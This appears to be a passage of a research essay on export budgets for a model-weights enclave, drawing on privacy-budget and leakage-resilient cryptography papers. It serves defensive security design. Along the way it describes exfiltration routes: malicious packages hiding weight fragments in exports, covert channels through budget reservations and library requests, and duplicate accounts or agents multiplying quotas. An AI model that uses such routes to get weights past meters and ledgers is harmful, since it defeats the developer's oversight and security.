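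Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues found that separate budgets would give a sound guarantee if each advertiser had its own data, with no overlap, and no shared limit could ever block a query. Because they consider this almost certainly unattainable on the web, they use a budget across all advertisers for their privacy guarantee and keep the individual budgets only as practical controls. The draft web standard the team worked on has adopted this design and includes a section on the limitations of individual budgets. An enclave does not meet the condition for separate budgets, since all its users study one model.

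### When pooling adds little

Adding up everyone's exports can overstate the total when people ask for the same thing. *DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) describes a database system for analysts trusted to different degrees, who are legally forbidden to share their answers but might do so anyway. If they all collude, the combined epsilon is at least the largest individual epsilon and at most the sum of them all. The system is designed to keep the combined epsilon at the lower bound for analysts who query the same table.

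Suppose Alice is entitled to an answer at an epsilon of 0.5 and Bob to one at 0.3. The system makes one noisy table of counts at 0.5 for Alice and adds more noise to a copy for Bob. Bob's copy contains nothing about the original data that Alice's lacks, so together they have only 0.5. If the system added independent noise to each answer, they could combine the two and reach 0.8. If Bob later qualifies for 0.7, the system makes a new noisy table from the original data at 0.2 and combines it with Alice's.

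Zhang and He tested this on census-style records of about 45,000 people, with each analyst asking 4,000 random questions about ranges of values. The shared noise helped only slightly with two analysts, but with six, the system answered roughly two to four times as many questions as a version that added independent noise for each analyst.

An enclave can use less of its common budget in the same way without noise. Suppose Alice needs a 200 MB file of activations at two bytes per value, and Bob needs the same activations but can accept one byte per value. If the gate makes Bob's file by keeping the first byte of each of Alice's values, the common ledger needs to record only 200 MB instead of 300 MB. If Bob exports first, the ledger records 100 MB for his file and another 100 MB when Alice receives the remaining bytes. As with rounding, the gate has to make both files itself.

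This helps most when many researchers want the same standard data. It doesn't help when forty projects study different layers. A thief would also have good reason to avoid overlap.

### Trying to work out who is pooling

A developer might prefer to set generous personal budgets and monitor the combined exports of groups. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example of such a monitor, designed for companies that sell predictions from a hosted model. It warns the owner if it finds any *k* users whose combined queries would let them rebuild the model to a set accuracy.

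Kesarwani and colleagues tested two ways to estimate how much of a model its users have extracted. One trains a copy of the model on the users' queries and the answers they received, then measures how much the copy has learned. The other compares the regions of the input space the users have explored with the regions into which the original model divides it. The tests used decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple questions. In one test, ten users attacked at once with 1,000 queries each. The estimated share of the model extracted was 28% for one user, 51% for three combined and 69% for five combined.

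Checking every group quickly becomes impractical, since forty researchers can form about 848 million groups of ten. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore start with the user who has learned the most, then repeatedly add whichever user would contribute most to the group. Choosing ten users out of forty this way takes 355 comparisons, though it may miss the group that has learned the most together.

A ledger in bits needs no such search. No group of *k* people can hold more bits than the *k* people with the largest totals, so the developer can sort the personal ledgers by total and add up the top *k*. The sum is a safe upper limit, but it doesn't show whether those people are working together.

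Burnat tried to detect cooperating accounts by the similarity of their queries. In tests with thirty accounts, groups of two to twenty sent identical, slightly altered or paraphrased queries. The detector found every group in 2,400 trials and raised false alarms in 4% of trials without a group. But because it relies on similarity, a group that deliberately varies its queries evades it. Burnat therefore calculates the guarantee from a maximum group size declared in advance, and uses the detector only to flag suspected violations. Thieves dividing up a weight file would each want a different part, so their exports might look less alike than those of honest colleagues.

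Another approach is to decide beforehand who could plausibly cooperate. Zhang and He propose a graph in which a line connects any two analysts who might collude. Each connected group then gets the full budget, on the assumption that separate groups never share. If the developer treated the five institutions as separate groups, it could give each one 45 GB and keep every group below a 50 GB payload.

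That would allow nine times as much research as a common limit of 25 GB, but it would fail if a single line were missing. A researcher with posts at two institutions connects them, and together they have 90 GB. An attacker who breaks into computers at both needs no connection between the researchers.

### Difficult cases

A researcher who works for two institutions can draw on both their budgets if she can choose which one each export counts against. It is safer to count the full file against both, because colleagues at either institution might obtain it. The common ledger still records the file once, since only one file has left.

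Joint projects need the same rule. Each institution that receives a file should record its full size, because dividing the size among the recipients would understate what each of them has. For example, five institutions with limits of 5 GB each could share 25 GB of exports, and each would have all 25 GB with only 5 GB recorded in its ledger.

Exports are harder to account for when a researcher changes employers. Suppose she exports 4 GB at one institution and then moves to another. Her personal ledger should go with her, or changing jobs would restore her budget. The old institution may still have her files, so its ledger should keep counting the 4 GB. She may also bring copies to the new institution. If it has already used 3 GB of its 5 GB limit, adding her files would put it 2 GB over before she exported anything there.

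The developer could refuse access until the new institution had enough room in its budget, but then she might never be able to continue her research. It could ask her to delete the files, but it has no reliable way to check that she did. Or it could leave the new institution's ledger unchanged and accept that the ledger no longer measures everything the institution might hold. None of these choices affects the common ledger, because the move sent no more data out of the enclave.

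Duplicate accounts defeat any limit that applies to accounts instead of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange over 16 million messages with its Claude models and train their own models on the answers. This averages fewer than 700 per account, which an ordinary busy customer could also reach. According to The Hacker News (2026), one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

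An enclave with forty vetted researchers is unlikely to admit thousands of false identities, but even one duplicate doubles a person's budget. Duplicates can also block other people's work by using up the common budget. *Big Bird*, by Tholoniat and colleagues, describes a malicious website that sends a visitor through a series of domains it controls, each of which uses its own allowance. In its example the common budget is eight times an advertiser's, so eight false advertisers could exhaust it in one visit. The paper's defence ties budget use to a person's real clicks and limits how many new domains can take part after each click. A developer that knows its researchers can instead check identities and keep one ledger per verified person.

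AI agents make the difference between accounts and people more important. If a researcher starts twenty agents, each with its own login and a 5 GB limit, that one person can receive 100 GB. The developer should count the agents' exports against the budget of whoever started them, and of anyone else who receives the output. Messages between agents inside the enclave don't count as exports, but if an agent runs outside, every reply it receives from the enclave does. Agents might also use up in a day a budget that a researcher had planned to spread over 25 weeks, though this doesn't change how much can leave in total.

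A ledger based on people's relationships doesn't help much against an attacker who compromises many honest researchers at once. The researchers might all use the same software package inside the enclave, or store their results with the same cloud service. A malicious version of the package could hide a different piece of the weights in each researcher's exports, and the attacker could later collect the files from the cloud service. With personal limits of 5 GB, 40 researchers could export 200 GB between them, so the package would need only a quarter of that space for a 50 GB payload, or a twentieth for a 10 GB payload. Every researcher would have followed the rules, and an investigator would find no conspiracy among them.

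### Nested ledgers

A developer can keep several kinds of ledger and allow an export only if every ledger it affects has enough room. Zhang and He's system sets limits for each analyst, each table and the whole database, and rejects a query that would exceed any of them. *Big Bird* likewise deducts each request from up to four budgets in a single step, and if any deduction fails, none takes effect.

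The next table shows how this could work for an enclave with a common limit of 5 GB. Alice and Bob work at different institutions, and both will receive a 200 MB file from their joint project.

| Ledger | Limit | Before the export | After the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 500 MB | 250 MB | 450 MB |
| Bob | 500 MB | 100 MB | 300 MB |
| Their project | 1 GB | 600 MB | 800 MB |
| Alice's institution | 2 GB | 1.1 GB | 1.3 GB |
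| Bob's institution | 2 GB | 1.7 GB | 1.9 GB |
| Everyone | 5 GB | 4.5 GB | 4.7 GB |

If Alice and Bob request another 200 MB file, the gate has to refuse it. The project and common ledgers have enough room, but Alice has only 50 MB left and Bob's institution has only 100 MB left. Even if Bob requested the file alone, it would exceed his institution's limit.

The smaller limits can add up to more than the shared one. Forty researchers with 500 MB each have 20 GB between them, and five institutions with 2 GB each have 10 GB, but the gate stops all exports once the total reaches 5 GB. This overbooking lets some people use capacity that others leave unused. When Zhang and He multiplied analysts' limits by 1.9 instead of 1.3, their system answered over 15% more queries at one setting. Its fairness score, which measures how well the answers match analysts' levels of trust, fell by about 10%.

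Refusals under a shared limit can also leak information. In an example from *Big Bird*, several advertisers take a first measurement and ask a follow-up question only if the result is high. A high result therefore uses more of the shared budget, and a newcomer whose query is rejected can infer that the result was probably high. This breaks the guarantee for the newcomer's individual budget. When a budget runs out, the browser sends an empty report that looks like any other, but that would be useless to a researcher waiting for a file. An enclave can refuse openly because the small fixed deduction for each request already covers the information in a refusal. If the refusal also identifies which ledger is full, the deduction has to be a few bits larger.

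The gate must check and update all the ledgers for one request before it processes the next. If 300 MB were left in the common budget and two requests for 200 MB each arrived at the same moment, a gate that checked both before deducting either would approve both and exceed the limit by 100 MB.

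## Dividing one common total

A common limit of 5 GB still applies no matter which researchers pool their exports, but it leaves each of them very little. If forty people shared it equally over 104 weeks, each could export about 1.2 MB per week, compared with 200 MB before. In the model with 10,000 numbers per layer, 1.2 MB holds the activations for sixty tokens, or two or three sentences.

The limit would hardly affect researchers who export only conclusions, since 1.2 MB holds sixty layer averages, or thousands of benchmark tables if the gate rebuilds them from the scores. It would hurt those who need raw data, because an equal share for the whole two years is 125 MB, less than one of the files that researchers used to export every week.

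Without a rule for sharing, the budget goes to whoever comes first. At the old rate it would run out in the first week, and nobody could export anything for the remaining 103 weeks. One person could exhaust it just as quickly, either by accident (by leaving a folder of raw logs in an archive, for example) or to block a rival's study. Fixed personal quotas prevent this but waste whatever their holders don't use. If ten of the forty researchers never export anything, 1.25 GB goes unused while others wait.

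### Comparing the rules

Most of the usual methods for sharing scarce computing resources assume the resource comes back, as Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Privacy Budget Scheduling*. A processor is free again once a program finishes, but nobody can reuse a privacy budget that a program has spent, and the same is true of exported bits. Luo and colleagues also assume that a request is worthless unless the system grants it in full. This fits many exports, because half a dataset may not answer the question.

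Suppose thirty of the forty researchers each need 40 MB over the two years and the other ten each need 500 MB. Together they need 6.2 GB, which is more than the gate allows.

| Rule | Small requests met | Large requests met | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served (large requests arrive first) | 0 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| First come, first served (small requests arrive first) | 30 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 300 MB |
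| Equal quotas of 125 MB | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 3.8 GB |
| Equal quotas that researchers can transfer, at best | 30 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 300 MB |
| Reserve of 500 MB, then small requests first | 30 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 800 MB, including the reserve |

First come, first served requires no judgement, but its results depend entirely on the order in which requests arrive. It also rewards exporting early, so researchers who expect the budget to run out will export files they might need later, which makes it run out sooner.

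Equal quotas waste most of the budget in this example. Letting researchers transfer unused allowance fixes that, because someone who needs 40 MB can give away the other 85 MB. Transfers don't change the total that can be exported, but they can concentrate it. A wealthy institution could buy everyone's spare allowance and hold most of the 5 GB, so the personal and institutional limits should still apply to whoever exports the data.

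A panel could instead divide the budget by merit. In *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation*, Ponte and Ferecatu (2026) propose a similar approach for companies whose website experiments reveal visitors' interests to outside trackers. They estimate how much each experiment's results would improve with 1% more privacy budget, then give more to the experiments that would improve most. In simulations based on 78 experiments, this substantially outperformed their benchmark allocations under the same firm-wide budget.

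A shop can estimate those returns because it counts clicks. The value of a safety study is much harder to forecast, and applicants have an incentive to exaggerate both its value and the data it needs. The developer also has a conflict of interest, since it may prefer studies that are unlikely to embarrass it. I think a merit panel is worthwhile for the few largest requests, provided the developer doesn't control it, but probably too much trouble for small ones.

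A reserve keeps part of the budget available for requests that nobody foresaw. *LAPRAS* (2026), a method for answering streams of database queries, sets aside part of its privacy budget as a safety buffer and halts if the buffer gets too small. The tested versions held back a sixth, a quarter or half of the total. An enclave could hold a reserve for urgent safety findings, such as evidence that the model conceals a dangerous ability. Such findings are mostly text, and a 50 MB reserve would cover fifty reports of 1 MB each. In the example, it would come out of the 300 MB left over, without displacing any request. Somebody other than the applicant has to decide what counts as urgent, because applicants would otherwise call every request urgent.

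None of these rules is reliably best. Khoshmehr and Beltran (2026), in *Residual Privacy Budgeting with Weighted Scarcity Allocation for Online Query Answering*, prove that when the budget is too small for everyone, no rule that decides on requests as they arrive can guarantee more than 1/*n* of what perfect foresight would achieve. For example, suppose the first applicant wants the whole 5 GB. If the gate grants the request and a hundred people then ask for 50 MB each, it has met one request instead of a hundred. If it refuses and nobody else applies, it has met none. A developer therefore has to choose a rule based on the requests it expects.

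### Releasing the budget gradually

Luo and colleagues' method balances serving people at once against saving some budget for latecomers. They built it into Kubernetes, a widely used system for assigning programs to machines in a data centre, to ration privacy budget among programs that train models on personal data. The budget starts locked. The operator picks a number *N*, and each of the first *N* requests unlocks one *N*th of the budget for everybody. The system then goes through the waiting requests, smallest first, and grants each in full if enough unlocked budget remains.

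Applied to the enclave with *N* set to 100, each request would unlock 50 MB, and three requests might go as follows.

1. Alice asks for 120 MB. Her request unlocks 50 MB, which is too little, so she waits.
2. Bob asks for 20 MB. Another 50 MB unlocks, Bob gets his file, and 80 MB remains. Alice still waits.
3. Carol asks for 10 MB. The unlocked amount rises to 130 MB, Carol gets her file, and the remaining 120 MB goes to Alice.

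Anyone among the first hundred who asks for 50 MB or less gets it immediately, because the request unlocks enough of the total to cover it. People who ask for more depend on what others leave unused.

When different programs want different parts of the data, Luo and colleagues give each part its own budget and rank each request by the largest share it needs of any one budget. An enclave with separate limits for especially valuable components of the model could do the same.

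In one simulation, three quarters of the programs asked for 1% of the budget and the rest asked for 10%. First come, first served satisfied 28 programs. Dividing the available budget evenly among the waiting programs satisfied between 20 and 38, because many received a partial share they couldn't use. The new method satisfied up to 100, the most that could fit. But 100 programs at 1% each use the whole budget, so at that setting no program that asked for 10% was satisfied. An enclave using this method could therefore export many benchmark tables but no activation files.

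The gain was smaller in a more realistic test with statistics and language models based on 43 million Amazon reviews. The method satisfied 17% to 75% more programs than first come, first served, depending on whether the guarantee protected single reviews or everything a person had written.

If fewer than *N* requests arrive, part of the budget stays locked forever. Luo and colleagues therefore also tested a version that unlocks the budget over time, regardless of how many requests arrive. For the enclave, this would unlock about 48 MB a week. This version guarantees that some budget will be available to later applicants, and it is easy to plan around, but a medium-sized request may wait indefinitely while smaller ones keep being granted first.

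People can exploit both versions by splitting their requests. Luo and colleagues prove that no program gains by misstating its needs, but their proof assumes that a program gets no value from receiving only part of what it requested. A researcher can cut a 120 MB file into twelve 10 MB pieces, jump the queue with each, and reassemble the file outside. The gate can prevent this by ranking people by their total exports so far, including the new request, and by letting each person unlock only one share.

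### Deliberate exhaustion

Luo and colleagues trust the people who submit programs to follow the rules. *Big Bird*, by Tholoniat and colleagues, is designed to handle websites that deliberately use up a browser's shared budget.

They first considered simpler defences. A limit on the number of requests is a poor fit because many requests from honest users use no budget. A limit on budget use per hour stops a sudden attack but not a slow one. Both objections apply to an enclave, where a thousand benchmark scores may use less of the budget than one carelessly exported file, and where a saboteur has two years to work.

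*Big Bird* applies two quotas to each measurement, in addition to the cap on new domains per click. One limits how much of the shared budget can go to ads shown on any single site, and the other limits how much can go to purchases on any single site.

The test used advertising data from 1.4 million devices. Without an attack, the median error in advertisers' results was 5.2%. When the browser had only a shared budget, an attacker with 25 false domains raised the median error to 48.5%. With quotas, it was 5.5% under the same attack. An attacker who knew every device's remaining quotas could still raise it to 28.6%, which Tholoniat and colleagues regard as a worst case that real attackers are unlikely to reach.

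With a shared budget of 8 units, a quota of 2 units per ad site worked well. A quota of half a unit blocked honest measurements and raised the median error to 14% even without an attack. A quota of 5 units let the attacker through, and the error under attack was about 20%.

Personal limits in an enclave have a similar range of useful values. If forty people share a 5 GB budget and each has a limit of 125 MB, nobody can use up anyone else's share, but nobody can use a colleague's spare capacity either. With a 500 MB limit, one saboteur can use up at most a tenth of the budget, but ten compromised accounts can use up all of it, as can a single person with a 5 GB limit.

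Tholoniat and colleagues choose quotas by measuring what ordinary users need and covering most of them. Covering 85% of the devices in their data required a shared budget of 8, while covering 99% would have required 32. A developer can't raise its total this way, because the payload limits how high the total can safely go. The developer has to start from the total and work out how many researchers it can properly support, which may well be fewer than forty.

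### Versions that reveal nothing extra when combined

Coordinating the noise in different people's answers, as in Zhang and He's database system, can make a group's total smaller than the sum of its members' shares, so the same budget supports more people.

Suppose a hospital lets Alice, Bob and Carol see a count of patients with noise of standard deviation 10, 20 and 30 respectively. If the hospital adds independent noise to each answer, Bob and Carol can combine theirs to reduce the standard deviation to about 16.6. All three can reduce it to about 8.6, which is more precise than Alice's answer alone.

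Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* by producing the most accurate answer first. The calculation uses variances (squared standard deviations) because the variances of independent noise add up.

1. The hospital adds noise with a variance of 100 to the true count and gives the result to Alice.
2. It adds fresh noise with a variance of 300 to Alice's answer and gives the result to Bob. His total is 400, a standard deviation of 20.
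3. It adds fresh noise with a variance of 500 to Bob's answer for Carol. Her total is 900, a standard deviation of 30.

Bob's answer is Alice's answer plus random numbers unrelated to the patients, and Carol's is Bob's plus more such numbers. Any group therefore knows exactly as much about the patients as its best-informed member.

That method requires knowing at the start who will get the most accurate answer. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (Andersson, Retschmeier and colleagues, 2025) lets people arrive in any order. Suppose Bob comes first and gets an answer with a variance of 400.

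1. Alice arrives and is entitled to a variance of 100. The hospital takes a fresh noisy reading of the true count with a variance of 133. It gives Alice a weighted average, one quarter Bob's answer and three quarters the new reading, which has a variance of exactly 100.
2. Dan arrives and is entitled to a variance of 200, between the other two. The hospital takes two thirds of Alice's answer and one third of Bob's, then adds fresh noise with a variance of 67. It doesn't need to look at the patients' records again.

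With these weights, Bob's answer looks exactly like a noisier copy of Dan's, and Dan's like a noisier copy of Alice's, as if the hospital had made Alice's first. For each new request, the hospital needs only the two existing versions closest to the requested accuracy.

Each person's answer is at least as accurate as if they had been the only one to ask. Andersson and colleagues confirmed this in a million simulated repetitions. The variance stayed at its minimum however many versions they released, while independent releases under the same overall budget became noisier as their number grew. Wang and colleagues compared their method with one that splits the budget into parts and averages the results. With Laplace noise and ten equal parts, averaging gives ten times the variance of a single answer. They also adapted their method to surveys in which each person randomises their own reply. An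 exact match is generally impossible there, but in tests with random privacy budgets, the error of their better version was at most 1.4 times the optimum.

The technique works for Gaussian and Laplace noise and for some whole-number versions, which practical systems often prefer because computers can't store most decimal numbers exactly. Andersson and colleagues left the discrete Gaussian, a whole-number version of the bell curve, as an open problem. Wang and colleagues showed that adding noise won't work in that case, because no independent noise can turn a discrete Gaussian with parameter 1 into one with parameter 1.1.

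### A shared library

Exact exports have no noise to coordinate, but the gate can still make a coarse copy from a fine one, as it did when Bob received only the first byte of each of Alice's activation values. It can also count the same result only once against the common budget.

Khoshmehr and Beltran prove how much this matters for noisy answers. Suppose a second analyst asks a question somebody has already asked, and needs no more accuracy than the first answer provides. A system that remembers every released answer uses no additional budget, while one that divides the budget among analysts and answers each from scratch uses the full amount again. If the second analyst needs more accuracy, the first system uses only the additional budget needed for the improvement. The waste under separate budgets can grow in proportion to the share of questions that are repeats.

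The developer could apply this to weights by exporting a library of standard results that every researcher can use. If it uses 2 GB of the 5 GB for activations on a fixed collection of texts, at one byte per value, the library covers 200,000 tokens, or about 300 pages. If the forty researchers divided the same 2 GB among themselves, each would have activations for seven or eight pages. Sharing a library uses by far the least of the budget of any way to give many people raw data, as long as they can agree on which texts and layers to include.

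Later exports can also be added to the library without using more of the common budget. The catalogue has to give each item's model version, texts, layer and number format, so that others can find it and tell whether it is what they need. Two files that differ in one of these respects may have little in common, and Khoshmehr and Beltran's main results likewise cover only exact repeats.

Personal and institutional ledgers need a different rule because everyone who can read the library has all of it. The developer can treat the library as already known to outsiders and apply the smaller limits to what each person exports beyond it. The library and all other exports together must still stay below 5 GB.

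Downloading from the library sends nothing new through the gate if the library is outside the enclave, but if it is inside, the choice of file can carry a message. A program that picks one of 1,000 files can send about 10 bits, even though outsiders already have every file. One that requests all 1,000 in an order of its choosing can send about 8,530 bits, which is only about a kilobyte but enough for 33 encryption keys. Each delivery from an inside library should therefore count as a few bits against the export budget.

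### Running the ledger

A budget for the life of a model depends on records that may have to last for years, through software updates, staff changes and crashes. The safest form is an append-only log, where the gate can add entries but nobody can change or delete them. Each entry gives the time, the requester, the recipients, the file's fingerprint, the amount charged and the new total. It also includes the previous entry's fingerprint, so anyone checking the log can detect a later alteration because the fingerprints no longer match. If the gate overcharges somebody, it adds a correcting entry and leaves the mistake visible. An organisation other than the developer should keep a copy, since the developer may one day want to alter the log to free up more of the budget.

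Checking the balance and charging the export in a single step gets harder with several gates. If each gate works from its own copy of the total, and the copies take a second to synchronize, two gates can approve exports against the same 200 MB within that second. Luo and colleagues store their balances in a database that keeps all its copies in agreement, so the gates check every request against the latest total. A developer with few exports could use one gate instead.

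It is safer for the gate to charge the budget before it sends the file. If it charges first and then crashes before sending, the ledger shows 200 MB too much, which is safe and easy to correct. If it sends first, a crash can leave an export that the ledger never records. In *Cookie Monster*, Tholoniat and colleagues have the browser deduct the budget when it creates a report, before the advertiser can use it. Each report carries a unique number, and the service that combines the reports accepts each number only once. An enclave's approvals need such a number too, so that nobody can reuse an approval to send the same file again or a different one.

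Researchers also need to know, before they start a two-week experiment, that they will be able to export its result. Luo and colleagues provide three commands that let a program reserve budget, spend it just before its results leave, and then return whatever it didn't need. The system can also take back a failed program's reservation. An enclave should make reservations expire, because a saboteur could otherwise keep the whole budget reserved without exporting anything.

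Reservations create a small leak if everyone can see the remaining balance. A program inside could reserve and return budget in a pattern, and an accomplice outside could read the pattern from the displayed balance. The developer can limit the leak by showing the balance only once a week, rounded to the nearest 100 MB. A 5 GB budget then has 51 possible readings, which carry at most 5.7 bits a week, or about 590 bits over two years.

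The ledger can't detect an export that bypasses it, so the developer also needs meters on the outgoing cables, such as the independently built ones that Greenblatt proposed. Somebody should compare the meters' count with the ledger's every week. Packet headers and repeated transmissions will make the meters read a few per cent higher, which probably explains a reading of 50 MB when the ledger shows 48 MB. If the meters show 70 MB, the gate should close until somebody has explained the difference. Each meter should also be able to cut the line by itself when its count reaches the limit, so that an attacker who controls the ledger's software still can't exceed the budget. Because a meter can't distinguish a new file from a repeat, a library inside the enclave would use up part of the limit with every delivery. This is another reason to keep the library outside, so that each item crosses the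 line only once.

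## When a spent budget may be restored

Once forty researchers have used up a 5 GB budget, some of them will ask the developer to restore it. They may cite a new year, a new team or an update to the model. A reset returns the ledger's total to zero, but it doesn't recover the files already exported. The reset preserves the guarantee only if those files no longer help anyone rebuild what the developer still protects.

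The counting bound turns this test into a calculation, because it also holds for a secret that has already partly leaked, as *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography with Key Derived from Sensitive Data* (2015) shows:

uncertainty after the new exports ≥ uncertainty after the old exports − size of the new exports

A full reset is safe only if the first term on the right is as large as it was before any exports began. If the old exports came from the same weights, the developer has to assume that they reduced this term by their full size. A developer who resets a 5 GB budget once therefore allows up to 10 GB of exports in total, whatever the ledger shows.

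### Calendar resets and rolling windows

A budget that refills every month limits only the rate of export. At 5 GB a month, 50 GB can leave in ten months and 120 GB in two years.

A budget that resets each calendar month also allows bursts. With a 5 GB monthly limit, researchers could export 5 GB on 31 January and another 5 GB on 1 February, getting a 10 GB payload out in two days. A rolling window, which limits the total over any 30 consecutive days, would make them wait 30 days to export the second 5 GB. It doesn't change the long-run rate, though, so they could still export a 50 GB payload in about nine months.

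Monthly allowances do no harm if their total stays within the lifetime budget. A 5 GB budget spread evenly over two years allows about 208 MB a month.

Apple's use of differential privacy led to a dispute over this kind of renewal. In 2016 the company announced that it would collect some usage data from people's devices, which would add noise to each record before sending it. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the settings by running the software and examining its code. Each record had an epsilon of 1 or 2, which is a common choice. But in one day a device could send two new words at 2 each, plus ten links into apps, one emoji and one search hint at 1 each, for a total of 16.

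The allowance renewed every day, so the possible loss was 16 times the number of days since the user had opted in, or 5,840 after a year. Unused allowance apparently carried over. In a database that Tang and colleagues printed, the emoji balance was 36, although the settings added only 1 a day. They urged Apple to publish its choices, give users some control, and set meaningful limits for each day and for the life of a device.

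Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes a privacy guarantee for each event, such as typing one emoji. Devices send their records once a day without identifiers, and the server discards internet addresses and any link between records. The digital rights group Access Now called these good protections but noted that the privacy loss, measured by epsilon, is still unbounded in the long run. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* lists one emoji record a day at an epsilon of 4 and a retention limit of 18 months. When Apple later described using differential privacy for Genmoji, its AI-generated emoji, it gave no lifetime limit.

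Daily renewal partly passes the test. People type new things each day, so a noisy report about Monday's emoji may reveal little about Tuesday's. But daily renewal fails the test for facts that stay the same, such as a person's favourite emoji or native language.

Ted's blog post *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* describes LinkedIn's monthly reports on the skills employers need. Each report uses an epsilon of 0.1 and covers five years of data, so a member whose skills don't change in that time counts in sixty reports, for a total epsilon of 6. Another LinkedIn service, which tells marketers who reads their posts, has an epsilon limit of 34.9 per analyst per month. By simple addition, one analyst could reach about 419 in a year.

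The guarantees for many other services on the list cover a limited period, such as a day for several Google products and six hours for Windows usage data. Guarantees for one-off releases, such as the 2020 US census, can apply per person.

Model weights don't change from one month to the next, so a calendar reset doesn't restore any protection. Apple's other protection, cutting the links between records, doesn't help either. It prevents the company from telling which reports came from the same person, but all exports from an enclave come from the same model.

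### New projects and new staff

A new project doesn't restore the common budget, because it studies the same weights. The developer can open a new project ledger, but earlier exports still count towards the common total. The same applies when one researcher replaces another.

Researchers may offer to delete their old files in return for new budget, but deletion is impossible to check and comes too late if an attacker already has a copy. Tightening security after a break-in likewise protects only files that haven't yet leaked.

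The developer may lower the total to correct an overcount, but must base the correction on the gate's own records of what left, not on a researcher's assurance that a file was harmless.

### Successor models

A new model justifies restoring the budget only to the extent that outsiders couldn't predict its weights from the old model's. Suppose the old model's exports total *E*, the new model's payload is *P*, and someone with the complete old model would need *D* more data to build a useful copy of the new one. Two limits then apply.

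1. The old exports can't help by more than their own size, so the outsider still needs at least *P* − *E*.
2. They can't help more than the complete old model would, so the outsider still needs at least *D*.

The outsider still needs the larger of these two amounts, so the new ledger should start at *E* or *P* − *D*, whichever is smaller. The table assumes that 4 GB has left and that the new payload is 50 GB.

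| New model | Additional data needed (*D*) | Help from the complete old model (*P* − *D*) | Starting charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model in a new file format | 0 | 50 GB | 4 GB |
| Fine-tuned (trained a little further) | 0.2 GB | 49.8 GB | 4 GB |
| Half the layers retrained | 25 GB | 25 GB | 4 GB |
| All but a small component retrained | 49 GB | 1 GB | 1 GB |
| Trained from scratch, with nothing predictable from the old model | 50 GB | 0 | 0 |

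Retraining half the layers doesn't reduce the charge, because all 4 GB of exported data may have come from the other half. File labels aren't reliable evidence of which layers the data came from, since a malicious program could hide weights from an unchanged layer in a file labelled as activations from a retrained one.

The developer can only estimate *D*, and a better method of predicting one model from another would lower it. The last row is therefore the best case. A model trained from scratch may have learned from the old model's answers or from much the same data, so an outsider with the old model might need less than the full 50 GB.

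Exports from the new model can also help someone rebuild the old one. If the developer makes ten fine-tuned versions of one model and gives each a fresh 5 GB budget, 50 GB can leave, and nearly all of it may describe weights that the ten versions have in common. Closely related models need to share one ledger for as long as any of them needs protection.

### Obsolescence

A model may lose its value before a slow leak finishes, and Rinberg and colleagues suggest that extremely slow leaks may be economically irrelevant to both sides. On this view, resetting the budget on a fixed schedule is acceptable if leaking the weights would take longer than the model stays valuable.

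The calculation depends heavily on the size of the payload. At a cap of 480 MB a week, a 50 GB payload would take two years to leave, but a 10 GB payload would take only 21 weeks. A model that will be obsolete in two years may still be among the best available after five months.

Delay also gives the developer more time to catch the thief. Brown and colleagues model this as a constant 0.1% chance of detection per day, though they call the figure highly situational. At that rate, a two-year theft has a 48% chance of escaping detection. If the thief needs only a fifth of the data, and so a fifth of the time, the chance rises to 86%.

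The word "economically" limits the argument to commercial value. A model loses commercial value when customers can buy a better one, but it keeps all its abilities. If it can help somebody make a biological weapon today, it can still do so in five years, probably on cheaper hardware. Better models don't make a stolen one less dangerous if their developers guard them well, because the stolen model may still be the most capable one a criminal can run without safeguards.

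Some dangers fade over time. A model that can find flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as people repair those flaws. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, keeping the old weights secret protects very little.

Greenblatt's compression scheme for Redwood Research already puts an older model at risk, such as GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 when the protected model is GPT-5. But he thought securing weaker models was at least somewhat important, and was unsure how important.

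A model's obsolescence can justify closing its export ledger, but not restoring the spent budget. If the developer can accept anyone having the model, it no longer needs to limit exports; otherwise, the old exports still count. Before closing the ledger, the developer should check whether any protected model descends from the old one. If the current model is a fine-tuned version that differs by 200 MB, anyone who obtains the old model needs only those 200 MB to have the current one, and a 5 GB budget for the current model would allow 25 times that amount.

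### Keys that refresh

Cryptographers have designed systems in which a leakage budget can safely refill. Earlier designs, including the bounded retrieval model, fix a limit on total leakage. *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks* (Dodis, Haralambiev and colleagues, 2010) limits only the leakage in each period and allows any number of periods.

1. The owner publishes a public key and keeps a matching secret key. Many different secret keys match the same public key.
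2. During each period, an attacker can learn any facts about the current secret key, up to a fixed number of bits.
3. At the end of the period, the owner uses fresh random numbers to turn the secret key into another one that matches, and erases the old one.
4. The attacker wins by producing any secret key that matches the public key.

One version tolerates leakage of up to about half the secret key in each period, and another, which relies on a different mathematical assumption, tolerates up to about a third. After three periods at one half, more bits have leaked than the key contains, so the counting bound no longer proves anything. Dodis and colleagues say this is why earlier proofs, which relied on the uncertainty left in the key, fail here.

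Their own proof uses two kinds of secret key, called good and bad, which both match the public key. Somebody who can make only one kind can't feasibly find a key of the other kind. The permitted leakage from a single period is too small for the attacker to tell which kind is in use.

The real system uses only good keys, so a successful attacker would have to produce a good key. If the good keys are replaced with bad ones, one period at a time, the attacker can't detect any of the changes and should go on producing good keys. By the end, it has seen leakage only from bad keys, which by design doesn't help it find a good one. Such an attacker therefore can't exist unless the underlying mathematical problem is easier than cryptographers believe.

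Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues reached similar results the same year in *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket*, using a more geometric method. Roughly, each secret key is a random point on a hidden plane inside a much larger space. A short message about one of these points looks almost the same as a message about a random point anywhere in the space, so it reveals almost nothing about the plane. The next key is a new random point on the same plane.

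They assume that the owner can erase the old key completely. If a copy stayed in memory, the attacker could extract a little of it in each period until they had the whole key. They also count leakage during the replacement against both the old period and the new one, because the memory at that moment determines both keys.

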